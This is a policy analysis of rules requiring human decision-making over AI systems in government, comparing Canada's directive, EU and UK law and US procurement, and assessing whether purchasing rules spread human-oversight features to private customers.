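|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 32 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 98 |

The system scores 98 of 169 points, or 58%. That puts it in Level III, which covers 51% to 75%, so a person must make the final decision on each benefit.

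A high mitigation score can change this result. If the department earns at least 80% of the maximum, or 62 of the 77 points, 15% is taken off the risk score. The score then falls from 98 to 83.3 points, or 49%, which puts the system at Level II. The 2023 directive lets a Level II system decide without direct human involvement. With 61 mitigation points, the department would get no deduction and a person would still have to decide. The 15% deduction can move any system with a risk score of roughly 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II.

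The deduction sensibly gives departments a reason to set up audit trails, data checks and a recourse process before launch, which make mistakes easier to find and correct. But departments also get credit in the mitigation questions for consultations and privacy measures, which will not reveal an error that a caseworker reading the file might notice, such as the software overlooking a specialist's report.

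Only one question covers the type of decision, and it is worth 8 points, less than 5% of the total. Questions about data are worth slightly more than questions about the system's impact. A system with the maximum score for both decision and impact, and zero on everything else, would have 60 points, or 36% of the total. A severe effect on someone's life is therefore not enough by itself to require a human decision, although no real system would score zero on everything else.

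Another instruction could lower scores for the systems that departments understand least. If the answer to a question is unknown, the department is told to choose the option with the lowest score, so an unknown answer to a risk question adds as few points as the question allows. Up to 55 points in Canada depend on data, and the 2024 US inventory showed that agencies sometimes have no documentation on the data behind a system they bought. The instruction has the opposite effect on mitigation questions, where a department loses credit if it doesn't know the answer. The Secretariat can also ask for documentary evidence, but a department will have trouble providing it if the vendor never shared the information.

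### What the person has to do

The Canadian government amended the directive on June 24, 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes in general terms, as stronger transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring. Its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a November 2024 draft, gives the detailed wording that officials were proposing. The table compares the human role in the draft with the role in the 2023 version.

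| | Levels I and II | Levels III and IV |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 version | The system may decide without direct human involvement | A person makes the final decision, and the process has specific points for human intervention |
| November 2024 draft | The system may decide, but staff take part in quality assurance and can override it | A person makes the final decision, reviews the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness, and can override it |

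In both texts, the department's most senior official must approve a Level III system before it goes into use, and the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, must approve a Level IV system. The Secretariat's page on the questionnaire, updated in May 2026, still describes human involvement as increasing with the level.

Canada's requirement that a person make the final decision is clearer than OMB's requirement of "suitable" oversight. In the disability example, a Canadian department with a Level III system could not let the software stop payments and have a supervisor check only a sample every Friday. But neither Canadian text sets a minimum time per case, so the invented benefits office with 2 minutes and 20 seconds for each file could still have a person formally make every final decision. The draft's duty to review the output for accuracy would make such quick decisions harder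 to defend.

The draft also required departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and each time a person overrode the system, and to use these records to find and correct problems. US agencies have no equivalent duty to count overrides. With such records, an auditor could see, for example, whether a reviewer had approved 3,000 recommendations in a row.

Canada's directive also affects vendors somewhat. A department that buys proprietary software must keep the right to access and test it, and to let outside experts do so, when an audit, investigation or court case requires it. The department must also obtain every released version of the software components. This is practical for a program that runs on the department's own servers, but the developer of a leading language model seems very unlikely to hand over each new version.

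People affected by a decision get more information than OMB guarantees. At the higher levels, a department must explain plainly to anyone denied a benefit how and why it made the decision. The draft specified that this explanation includes how officers used the system's output. A claimant who learns that the software relied on last year's medical report, for example, would know what to challenge.

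### Whether Canadian departments comply

The Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees compliance. A department that wants an exception needs approval from the assistant deputy minister responsible for the project and from its own chief information officer, and must then apply to a government-wide review board. This is stricter than the US waiver, which an agency's own chief AI officer can grant.

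It is less clear what happens to a department that ignores the directive. Under the 2023 version, the consequences could include any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Treasury Board finds appropriate. The 2024 draft deleted that passage and assigned the government's chief information officer to monitor departments and recommend improvements. The Act would have stayed in force, so the Treasury Board would presumably have kept its powers, but the draft emphasized advice more than punishment.

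There is little public evidence of compliance. Departments must publish their impact assessments, and by August 2024 they had published 22, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group. That seems low for about 97 institutions more than four years after the rule began to cover new systems, but the compliance rate can't be calculated because nobody outside government knew how many systems needed an assessment. Scassa wrote in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments are meant to be on the government's open data portal "and some are".

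Deshaies, one of the officials who oversee the assessments, told the World Privacy Forum for *AI Governance on the Ground* that the assessments had improved over five years but still varied in quality. He thought assessments were more robust when departments worked with his team, which they are not required to do. A department can therefore score its own system without the team's help, and that score determines whether a person has to make the decision.

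Canada's government launched its first public register of federal AI uses on November 28, 2025 (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Outsiders can now search it for systems that help decide individual cases and check whether each has a published assessment, which would give a better estimate of compliance with the paperwork requirements. To learn whether people really make the decisions at Level III, they would need records of individual cases, including overrides.

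### Legislation in the EU and the UK

The EU's AI Act binds vendors directly, whether they sell to a ministry or a bank. AI that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits counts as high-risk. The vendor must design such a system so that a person can interpret and override its output and stop the system. The organization using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties now start in December 2027. The Act does not require a person to approve each decision, except in certain uses of biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match. A benefits office could therefore let the software stop payments, as long as trained staff were supervising it and could intervene.

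Public buyers in the EU can also use voluntary model contractual clauses for AI. Under these clauses, the supplier owes the buyer duties similar to those in the Act, including human oversight. A lighter version exists for systems that are not high-risk. A buyer who adopts the clauses can ask for a working override before the Act requires one, but has to enforce the term itself. Once the Act's duties apply, a national authority will be able to act against a vendor even if the buyer did not negotiate oversight. Contracts could still cover what the Act leaves open, such as how many cases the software may send to one reviewer in a day.

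In the UK, the main binding rule on human involvement is data protection law, which applies to companies as well as public bodies. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from an innovation office that works with London's local authorities, explains that Article 22 of the UK GDPR covers decisions that are "solely automated" and have legal or similarly significant effects. People subject to such decisions have the right to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. This gives the man with the disability benefit a legal right of his own, which OMB's memorandum does not.

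Article 22 has a weakness similar to one in OPM's hiring guidance. It covers only solely automated decisions, so an office can take a decision outside it by adding a human reviewer. LOTI notes that the review has to be more than a token gesture and that other duties may still apply. But the person who receives the decision letter can't see what the reviewer did, and so can't tell whether the review was real. The ICO (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, reported evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. It was updating its guidance because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which LOTI expects to relax the restrictions in Article 22.

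In its AI Playbook, the UK government asks departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages, but the playbook is guidance and creates no comparable right. Since 2024, an Australian administrative policy has required federal agencies to name officials accountable for implementing it. That makes it easier to find out who is responsible for an agency's AI, though an accountable official does not have to see individual claims.

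### How American cities buy AI

Many American cities have no office like the Treasury Board Secretariat or OMB to write detailed rules for them. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson and Dotan (2024) interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven cities. They found that purchasing routines, many based on decades-old laws and norms, determine which AI a city buys and who has power over it afterwards. A city with a careful policy on human review may be unable to apply it if a purchase never reaches the staff who know about AI, which can easily happen when an employee pays for a tool with a purchasing card.

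Some of the seven cities that Johnson and Dotan studied had started to adapt their purchasing to deal with harm from algorithms. They concluded that existing reform initiatives do not fully address the problems employees had faced in real purchases. Because the study was qualitative and covered only seven cities, it can't be used to estimate how common each purchasing routine is.

The GovAI Coalition, which state and local governments formed in 2023, tries to make up for the limited expertise of individual buyers. It now has more than 600 public-sector members, and over 50 vendors take part in its activities. Its best-known template is the AI FactSheet, a set of 23 open-ended questions for vendors about their system's design, data, performance and intended use. More than 300 public organizations use it. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, and vendors generally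 have to complete one to join or to sell to member agencies.

### Whether vendors' answers help

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined whether the FactSheet gives buyers the information they need. They interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and analyzed 39 completed FactSheets. Two researchers independently scored how much the answers disclosed, using a three-point scale developed by the Center for Democracy & Technology, and then settled their disagreements.

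Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for. Of the 39 FactSheets, 16 received the top score for describing intended use and its limits, while 22 received the lowest score for describing training data. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its dataset "with proprietary methods". Even the vendors that named a type of data, such as old permit applications from city departments, rarely identified the cities or people it came from.

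The answers on performance were especially poor. Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 reported no results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Others gave a figure that a buyer could not interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported a test on publicly available data. Some answered the performance question with savings, including a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". That figure is useful to a manager with a backlog, but it doesn't measure the quality of the reports.

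These gaps matter for human control because a reviewer needs to know where the software tends to fail. If a vendor discloses that its system often misses handwritten notes, a caseworker can check those first. One vendor stated that it managed algorithmic bias through "a mandatory human review process". But reviewers may follow biased advice as readily as fair advice, as the European hiring and lending experiment found, so the city should ask what the review consists of and who is supposed to do it.

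Several vendors said little because they worried that public records laws would let competitors read their answers. Others could not answer fully because they had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data had gone into it. GSA's flow-down addresses a similar problem by placing duties on some suppliers, whereas the FactSheet is written as if one vendor knows the whole system.

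The FactSheet also has to serve incompatible purposes. Agencies want to assess a product's quality and risks, but vendors see a public registry as a place to find customers. One small vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its answers. Some buyers were content with this, including a finance specialist at a small city who said it didn't matter how the AI was programmed, only how it solved the problem. The coalition mainly checks that a FactSheet is complete and leaves each government to judge whether the answers are accurate.

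The sample comes from vendors that had submitted a FactSheet to the coalition, and they may be more open than vendors that had not. The researchers worked with the coalition's leadership and took part in its meetings. This could have made them sympathetic to the template, which makes their criticism of it more credible. They are also AI experts, so ordinary purchasing staff might learn even less from the vendors' answers than they did.

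Kuehnert and colleagues still found the FactSheet useful for starting a conversation. One public employee described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the city not to hold the answer against it. The city and the vendor could then work on the system together. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify a product's quality from its FactSheet alone, and suggest adding independent audits, pilots and ways for governments to share their experience.

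A city can test a product's human oversight features instead of asking about them. Abbasi and colleagues propose asking bidders for demonstrations or prototypes, then having representative users work through realistic scenarios before the buyer accepts the product. For example, a caseworker could receive a file with a deliberate error, try to override the recommendation, and check that the payment continues and the log records what she did. The vendor would not have to reveal its methods. A small city may lack the staff to run such a test, but it could use the results from another coalition member that had bought the same product.

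Specific legal requirements might also produce better information than open-ended questions. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest studying how vendors respond to New York City's Local Law 144, which specifies how to audit hiring software for bias, including which ratio to calculate. The law doesn't address human control, but a comparable rule on oversight could require vendors to report how often reviewers caught errors planted in a standard set of cases.

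### When a person must decide, and who enforces it

Canada's directive is the only rule here that requires a person to make the final decision across many kinds of government work. The table includes OMB's use memorandum for comparison.

| Instrument | Type and force | Trigger | Human role | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Administrative rule, binding on departments | System makes or supports an administrative decision | Person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV | Treasury Board and its Secretariat |
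| EU AI Act | Legislation, binding on vendors and users | High-risk use, from December 2027 | Trained person can override or stop the system | National authorities |
| EU model clauses | Purchasing terms, voluntary | Buyer adds them to a contract | Supplier makes oversight possible | The buyer, under the contract |
| UK GDPR, Article 22 | Legislation, binding on public and private bodies | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Person can obtain human intervention | ICO and the courts |
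| UK AI Playbook | Administrative guidance | Government use of AI | Meaningful control at the right stages | No separate penalty |
| Australian AI policy | Administrative rule, binding on most federal agencies | Agency use of AI | Named officials accountable for the policy | Mainly the agencies themselves |
| GovAI FactSheet | Purchasing template, voluntary unless a buyer requires it | Agency or coalition requests it | None set | Coalition checks completeness |
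| OMB use memorandum | Administrative rule, binding on agencies | High-impact use | Oversight "suitable" for the use | The agency and OMB |

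## How a purchasing rule could change what private customers get

A private disability insurer may buy the same claims software as a government agency, but OMB cannot require the insurer to have a person approve each decision to stop payments. The fifth premise is that the insurer gets that safeguard anyway because the vendor built it for the government. This is most likely when the vendor needs the government's business and would find it expensive to treat public and private customers differently, but neither condition is true of the largest AI developers.

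### What would count as spillover

Suppose an agency's contract requires a vendor to build an approval step that holds each termination of benefits until a caseworker agrees to it. For a private insurer that buys the same software, the step may be only an option in the settings menu, or it may be on by default. The insurer may also use the step, with staff who read the files and sometimes refuse a termination.

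These outcomes are easy to confuse because in all of them the vendor can truthfully advertise that its product supports human oversight, but only actual use is a norm. If the vendor has 100 private insurers as customers, all 100 might have the approval step, 40 might receive it switched on, and 10 might still have staff reviewing terminations a year later. Judged by product features, the rule would look like a complete success, yet people insured by the other 90 companies would be no better protected than before. If four of the ten had always reviewed terminations, the rule would have changed the conduct of only six.

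A researcher could confirm from the manual that the step exists and check the default by installing the software. To find out whether insurers use the step, she would need their records, which they have little reason to publish.

### Six routes to private customers

A government requirement could reach the insurer in at least six ways.

| Route | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The vendor sells one product to everyone | A separate government version costs more than giving the feature to private customers |
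| Flow-down terms reach suppliers | The supplier accepts the terms and changes the service it sells to everyone |
| The specification becomes an industry standard or audit checklist | Private buyers ask for proof that a product meets it |
| Courts and insurers treat it as reasonable care | Firms without the safeguard face higher damages or premiums |
| Trained staff move to other employers | Agencies really practice the review, and the new employer gives staff time for it |
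| Other governments copy the text | They ask for the same feature and buy enough to matter |

Flow-down can, on paper, bind a company that has no government contract, but it may not change what that company's private customers get. Mondaq gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells document analysis to the Department of Veterans Affairs and uses another company's AI model. Under GSA's March draft, the firm would have been responsible for the model provider's compliance, although its only agreement with that provider was a standard online contract it could not negotiate. A firm that size can't make a large provider redesign its service. Even if the provider accepted the terms, it could apply them only to government data and leave other customers' service unchanged.

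An audit checklist would reach more firms, but auditors tend to check what is easy to check. They can confirm in a minute that an approval step exists, whereas finding out whether anyone reads the files takes days.

Courts and insurers have a better chance of changing what firms do. A man whose private insurer wrongly stopped his payments could argue in court that a careful company would have had someone check the decision, as federal agencies do. The insurer's lawyers would reply that OMB requires only "suitable" oversight and that GSA asks vendors for "commercially reasonable" means, a standard that depends on what companies already do.

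Liability insurance could influence firms without a lawsuit in each case. Tomei and colleagues describe commercial building owners who responded to rising premiums with improvements such as new roofs and got better rates. An insurer could similarly charge less to firms that review their software's decisions. It would first need evidence that the review reduces losses, and Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that opaque AI systems are hard for insurers to assess.

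Staff who change jobs bring their old office's actual practices with them. A supervisor who learned to check the agency's list of terminations every morning might suggest doing the same at a private insurer, but one from an office where nobody opened the list would bring the habit of ignoring it.

If other governments copied the rule, the market it covers could grow considerably. OpenAI's latest agreement with GSA is open to federal, state, local and tribal governments, and the company estimates that it extends access to about 23 million people, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Vendors would find it hard to ignore an approval step that all those governments demanded. But the governments compared so far ask for different things, and a vendor that faces ten different requirements has good reason to build settings that each customer can adjust.

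### When a vendor keeps one version

Ben Dor and Coglianese relied mainly on the one-product route. A simple model shows when a vendor would take it.

Let S be the yearly cost of keeping a separate government version, including the engineers, testing and support it needs. Let N be the net yearly cost of giving the feature to private customers. N is the cost of the extra support they need, plus the profit lost from customers who dislike the feature, minus the profit gained from customers who want it. The vendor keeps one version if S is greater than N.

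The vendor's profit on government sales, before these costs, must also exceed the cost of building the feature plus S or N, whichever is smaller. Otherwise, the vendor is better off leaving the government market, and the rule changes nothing for private customers.

Suppose the claims software vendor earns $8 million a year from agencies and $40 million from private insurers. Building and maintaining the approval step costs $1 million a year, and a separate government version would cost another $3 million. If private insurers had to use the step too, supporting them would cost an extra $1 million. The vendor would also lose $2.5 million in profit from insurers that wanted faster processing and gain $1.5 million from insurers that valued the check, so N is $2 million. The table shows the results in millions of dollars a year and leaves out the $40 million the vendor earns from private customers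 in any case.

| Vendor's choice | Government profit | Building the step | Keeping versions apart | Change in private profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval step for everyone | 8 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 5 |
| Separate government version | 8 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 4 |
| One version with an on/off setting | 8 | −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Leave the government market | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the on/off setting, the vendor would give the step to everyone, because it would earn $1 million more that way than by keeping two versions. This is the spillover predicted in the fifth premise.

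The result depends heavily on the vendor's profit from private customers. In this example, N is 5% of that profit. If that percentage holds and S stays at $3 million, the vendor keeps one version only while its private profit is below $60 million. Above that, annoying private customers costs more than maintaining a second version. The route therefore works best for vendors with few private customers, which limits how many people it can reach.

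The on/off setting nearly eliminates the cost of selling separate versions. A manufacturer may need a second production line to make two versions of a machine, but a software company can write one program that checks which kind of customer is using it. In the example, testing the program in both modes costs $100,000 a year, and the vendor earns $6.9 million by switching the step on for agencies and off for insurers. It could earn even more by letting the insurers that want the step turn it on. Every insurer would then have the control in its software, but most would have no reason to know about it.

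Some features are harder to leave out of the private product than others. If a requirement changed how a developer trains a model, the developer would have to train and maintain a second model to offer private customers a version without the change. A record of the steps an AI system takes may also stay in the private product, because the vendor gains little by removing it. An approval step is unusually easy to remove because it comes at the end of the process, and vendors have a reason to remove it because it slows everything down.

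A recent export restriction had the kind of effect that the one-version model predicts. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two models made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the company disabled them for all customers to ensure it complied, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Presumably it could not reliably separate the permitted customers in the time it had. The government later lifted the restrictions. A purchasing rule is different, because an export restriction carries legal penalties and can arrive suddenly, whereas a vendor bidding for a contract has months to add a setting.

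### Why a private firm might switch the control on

An insurer might decide the approval step is worth having even if it is off by default. A formula that Tomei and colleagues use to value uncertain AI investments helps explain when. The risk-adjusted value is E − λσ, where E is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation of the return (how widely it could vary), and λ is how strongly the firm dislikes that uncertainty.

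Suppose an insurer expects to save $10 million a year by letting the software stop payments without human review, with a standard deviation of $6 million because a run of mistakes could be expensive. Hiring reviewers reduces the expected saving to $9.2 million and the standard deviation to $4 million. If λ is 0.5, the unreviewed system is worth $7 million and the reviewed system $7.2 million, so the insurer uses the review step. If λ is 0.3, the unreviewed system is worth $8.2 million and the reviewed system $8 million, so the insurer leaves the step off.

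Tomei and colleagues think λ is low when firms are excited about AI, so many private buyers may currently care little about this kind of safeguard. The formula also includes only the insurer's gains and losses. A man who misses his rent because of a mistaken termination affects the calculation only if he sues, complains to a regulator or takes his business elsewhere. Legal liability could therefore do more than a purchasing rule to make insurers use a control they already have.

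### Government-only editions

AI companies already maintain separate products for government. FedScoop's *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’* reported that in October 2026 Google introduced Gemini for government services, which combines the general Gemini platform with skills for public employees and connections to systems they use often. Anthropic sells Claude for Government alongside Claude for Enterprise. The government edition is authorized at the "High" level of FedRAMP, the federal program that checks the security of cloud services, and became generally available on September 30, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026).

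OpenAI's first deal with GSA seemed closer to offering everyone the same product. Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* quotes a GSA spokesperson as saying that agencies would get "the same version of ChatGPT" that GSA had previously offered at $191 per user. But that remark was about price, and both OpenAI and xAI, the developer of Grok, had entered the federal market with products specifically for government (FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*).

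These companies have separate editions largely for security and integration, but the editions also weaken the case for spillover. A company that already pays for a government edition can add an approval step to that edition alone at very little extra cost. In the model, it has already spent S, so it will leave the step out of the private edition if private customers object at all.

The government editions share underlying models with the commercial products, so a requirement that changed a model's training could also affect private users. But the oversight terms in the GSA clause, such as the means to intervene and the summary of steps, mostly concern the software around the model, which a company can vary from one edition to another.

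### How much the federal government buys

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examined 1,743 new federal contracts whose descriptions mentioned AI, covering September 2023 to March 2026. The government had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, and their potential value was $91.8 billion.

The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of that potential value. All other agencies together account for about $1.1 billion over thirty months of contracts, including $138 million at the Department of Health and Human Services. Some of the Defense Department's AI belongs to national security systems, which OMB's rules on human control do not cover. The rules therefore apply to contracts worth much less than $91.8 billion, but these figures don't show how much less.

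Counts also vary with what researchers treat as an AI contract. GovWin's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) found $5.6 billion in commitments over three fiscal years and growth of only 6%. Commitments in the data from Denford and colleagues, by contrast, rose more than tenfold between the last two periods, which differ in length. By either count, AI is well under 1% of the roughly $793 billion that the government committed to contracts in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025 (interactive dashboard)* (2026).

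Much of this money goes to large contractors that build or run systems, so the developers of AI models receive only part of it. Those developers received almost nothing from GSA's 2025 agreements. OpenAI charged $1 per agency for ChatGPT Enterprise (GSA, 2025), which OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) described as "essentially no cost". Google charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini, and xAI charged $0.42 for Grok (GSA, 2025). If all 441 federal agencies that Denford and colleagues count had accepted all three offers, they would have paid about $833 in total.

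By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders under GSA's AI offers, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people. A GSA official said prices would "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. OpenAI now charges agencies by use at half its usual price, and Anthropic does so at a 40% discount (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Neither deal commits the government to a minimum purchase. Google extended its cheap offer again in November (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

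### How much AI companies need it

Anthropic reported about $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI took in $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The two companies have calculated revenue differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) put OpenAI's annualized sales at about $50 billion at the end of November. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes about six days to bring in $1.1 billion, the potential value of all those civilian contracts.

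In the prospectus for Anthropic's public share sale, government agencies account for less than 1% of revenue, according to Mint, and the five largest customers account for about 25%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. On average, each of those five customers therefore brings in at least five times as much revenue as all government agencies combined. If the five wanted an approval step in the standard product, they would have a better chance of getting it than GSA would.

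The government's share might be larger if President Trump had not ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using the company's models. But the government would still be a minor customer if its share were several times larger. Mondaq warned that GSA's March draft could make federal sales uneconomic for companies that earn little from them, so agencies would have to buy from smaller and less capable vendors. GSA later withdrew some of the terms companies found hardest to accept. This is consistent with the government having limited bargaining power, although those terms also had other problems.

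In some ways, the government has more influence than revenue suggests. Companies would not sell their products for less than a dollar unless they wanted something else, probably future sales, public employees familiar with the product, or the prestige of having the government as a customer. Anthropic warned investors that the government's view of it could affect its relations with commercial customers. A company that values these things may well agree to build an approval step for agencies, but it can do so without changing what private customers receive.

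### Vendors that depend on government customers

Some companies depend much more on government work. Mint noted that SpaceX called its relationships with US agencies critical to its business when it filed to sell shares. Vendors of benefits, policing and health software probably also depend on government work to varying degrees, though comparable revenue figures are hard to find.

A company that makes software for public benefits offices has few other customers. If agencies insist on an approval step, the company will build one, and it may not make a version without it for its few private customers. The same is true of police software. Governments can therefore demand a great deal from these vendors, but the result would affect few private customers. States, counties and cities run many benefits programs and most police departments, so a federal rule would have more effect on these vendors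 if states and cities adopted the same text.

Health software is a more promising case because public and private hospitals do much of the same work. Private hospitals need tools like those the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to help review colonoscopies and breast exams. A vendor might depend on the department enough to accept its terms and also have many private customers to pass them on to. Doctors and nurses who learned a review procedure at a veterans' hospital could take it to their next job. But a private hospital could switch off an approval step if its doctors had no time to use it. Many doctors would also check an AI system's reading of a scan without any purchasing rule, so to identify spillover, researchers would need to know what private hospitals did before the department set its terms.

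## Evidence that purchasing rules have spread to private markets

The best evidence for the fifth premise comes from construction and hiring, where researchers have records from before and after a government rule applied. In California, private developers built more green buildings after their cities required public projects to be green. Some federal contractors kept changing whom they hired after their contracts ended. Both findings are evidence that the effects of purchasing rules can spread beyond government contracts, but neither applies easily to human control over AI, and there is much less evidence on AI itself.

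### Green buildings in California

By 2008, 40 California cities had adopted a green building policy. Most of these policies required new public buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a certificate that the nonprofit US Green Building Council launched in 1998. A building earns LEED points for features that range from bike racks to the cleanup of a polluted site, and the total determines the level of its certificate. Architects, engineers and other professionals can take an exam to become accredited in LEED.

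Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, used data on 735 California cities from 2001 to 2008 to study whether green rules for government construction changed what private developers built. When they measured the effect in cities that adopted the rules, they left out seven that also imposed green rules on private construction, so the remaining rules applied only to the government's own projects.

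Cities that adopt such rules tend to be larger, richer and more environmentally minded than others, so their developers might have built green buildings anyway. Simcoe and Toffel therefore compared 26 adopting cities with 180 others that had similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among their registered cars, a rough sign of residents' environmental tastes. The two groups were also similar on measures not used for matching, such as income and the number of solar installations. Simcoe and Toffel excluded the four largest cities because they had no suitable match.

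Simcoe and Toffel also studied cities that had no rule but bordered one that did. They compared these neighbors with a separate set of matched cities.

| | Cities with a rule | Neighbors without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cities studied | 26 | 80 |
| Matched comparison cities | 180 | 291 |
| Extra private buildings registered for LEED, per year since the rule | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Extra accredited professionals, per year since the rule | 9.2 | 0.7 |

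By these estimates, a city whose rule was three years old in 2008 had about six more private LEED registrations than it would have had without the rule. The effect is large, since the average in this comparison was 7.4 registrations over the whole period.

Neighboring towns help rule out another explanation. A city that wants green buildings might also give developers faster permits for them, and private construction there would then respond to the permits, not the purchasing rule. The city can't speed up permits in neighboring towns, so its permits wouldn't explain an increase in green construction in those towns.

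The results are less secure when the same cities are compared before and after the rule. The increase in private registrations was not statistically significant for the 26 adopting cities, though it was for the larger group of neighboring cities. However, professionals in the neighboring cities were already gaining accreditation faster than those in the comparison cities before the rules took effect. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public discussion of a coming rule may explain this.

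### How the green building rules reached private developers

Simcoe and Toffel did not find the patterns expected under two explanations of how a purchasing rule might work. The rule might make developers and tenants aware of LEED, in which case it should have had more effect in cities where people already cared about the environment. It might instead make green construction cheaper by giving local suppliers more business, in which case the effect should have been stronger in small cities, where suppliers have less competition and fewer projects to learn from.

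They favor a third explanation, that the city's own projects gave local architects and contractors a reason to learn the green building standard and take the exam. Few had learned it before because few developers were asking for green buildings, and developers hesitated to plan them without professionals who knew the standard. Once more professionals had taken the exam, private developers could hire them. This also explains the effect on neighboring cities, since architects and contractors work across city borders.

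To test whether the supply of professionals affects developers, Simcoe and Toffel looked at rules in cities 25 to 50 miles away. They assumed that these rules could influence a local developer only by increasing the number of accredited professionals within reach. More professionals did lead to more green buildings. A separate analysis found an effect in the other direction too, with each private registration leading to about three more accredited professionals in the same city. The explanation that developers and professionals had been waiting for each other requires both effects, but the effects do not prove it.

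Something similar could happen with human control over AI. A private insurer may not ask for an audit of its claims reviewers because few auditors know how to do one, and auditors may not learn because few insurers ask. If agencies regularly bought such audits, they could create a profession that insurers could hire from. But LEED had one list of points and one exam for everyone, while OMB asks only for "suitable" oversight, so an auditor trained to check what one agency means by that could find that the next agency means something else.

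Simcoe and Toffel advise caution about expecting purchasing rules to spread in markets where the government buys little, the private buyer gains little directly and the technology is mature. Public bodies accounted for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, but government agencies account for less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. Several studies had found that LEED buildings charged 3% to 5% more rent, while an insurer that makes its staff read every file before stopping a benefit cannot count on a similar gain. Only the point about maturity makes spread more likely for AI, since buyers have not yet settled on a standard way to review an AI system's decisions.

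The study also measured registrations, not energy use. LEED mainly rewards a building's design. Some engineering studies found that certified buildings use less energy, but other observers have doubted that all of them do. A developer can get certification for a building that wastes energy, much as an insurer can own claims software with an approval step that its staff never use.

### Hiring after a federal contract ended

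The second study is about conduct, so it is more relevant to human control. Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965, required federal contractors to take "affirmative action" against discrimination in employment. Firms with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more had to write a plan for each workplace and make a good-faith effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce.

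This duty covered all of a contractor's workplaces, including those that did no government work. A change in hiring during the contract was therefore compliance with the rule, even at a factory that sold only to private customers. Spillover could begin only after the contract ended, when the firm was free to return to its old hiring practices.

Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, studied workplaces after their firms stopped being contractors. He used forms that larger employers file each year on the race and sex of their staff, covering 1978 to 2004. His main sample had 36,030 workplaces whose firms became contractors during that period and later stopped, which he compared with about 162,000 whose firms never appeared as contractors.

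Before the first contract, the Black share of employees followed the same trend at the future contractors as at the other workplaces. It then began to rise, and five years later it was about 0.8 percentage points higher. That is between one and two people at the average workplace in this sample, which had 170 employees. In the five years after the firm's last contract, the share rose by roughly another 0.8 points. The increase was still visible more than a decade after the duty ended.

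Miller found little support for the idea that the effect lasted because firms expected to win another contract and wanted to be ready. Former contractors were about as likely to win a future contract as firms that had never held one, and the effect was just as persistent at firms that never won another. The pattern was also similar at workplaces that grew, so it was not merely a result of firms shrinking when they lost government business.

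Miller's explanation is that the duty made firms better at judging applicants. A firm might have trained personnel specialists, developed job tests or built relationships with schools and employment agencies. Once it had paid for these, it would keep using them because they helped it find good employees. His evidence for this is suggestive, and he cannot rule out other explanations, such as managers changing their beliefs about Black applicants after working with more Black colleagues.

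Earlier work by Kurtulus, which Miller discusses, used one of the same datasets but estimated a smaller effect, an immediate increase of less than 0.1 points that disappeared within about four years. Miller argues that comparisons like hers understate the effect because some of the firms they count as non-contractors are former contractors that still hire differently. Studies of AI vendors could have the same problem. If a vendor without government customers copies an approval step from a rival that has them, researchers can no longer use that vendor to estimate what would have happened without the rule.

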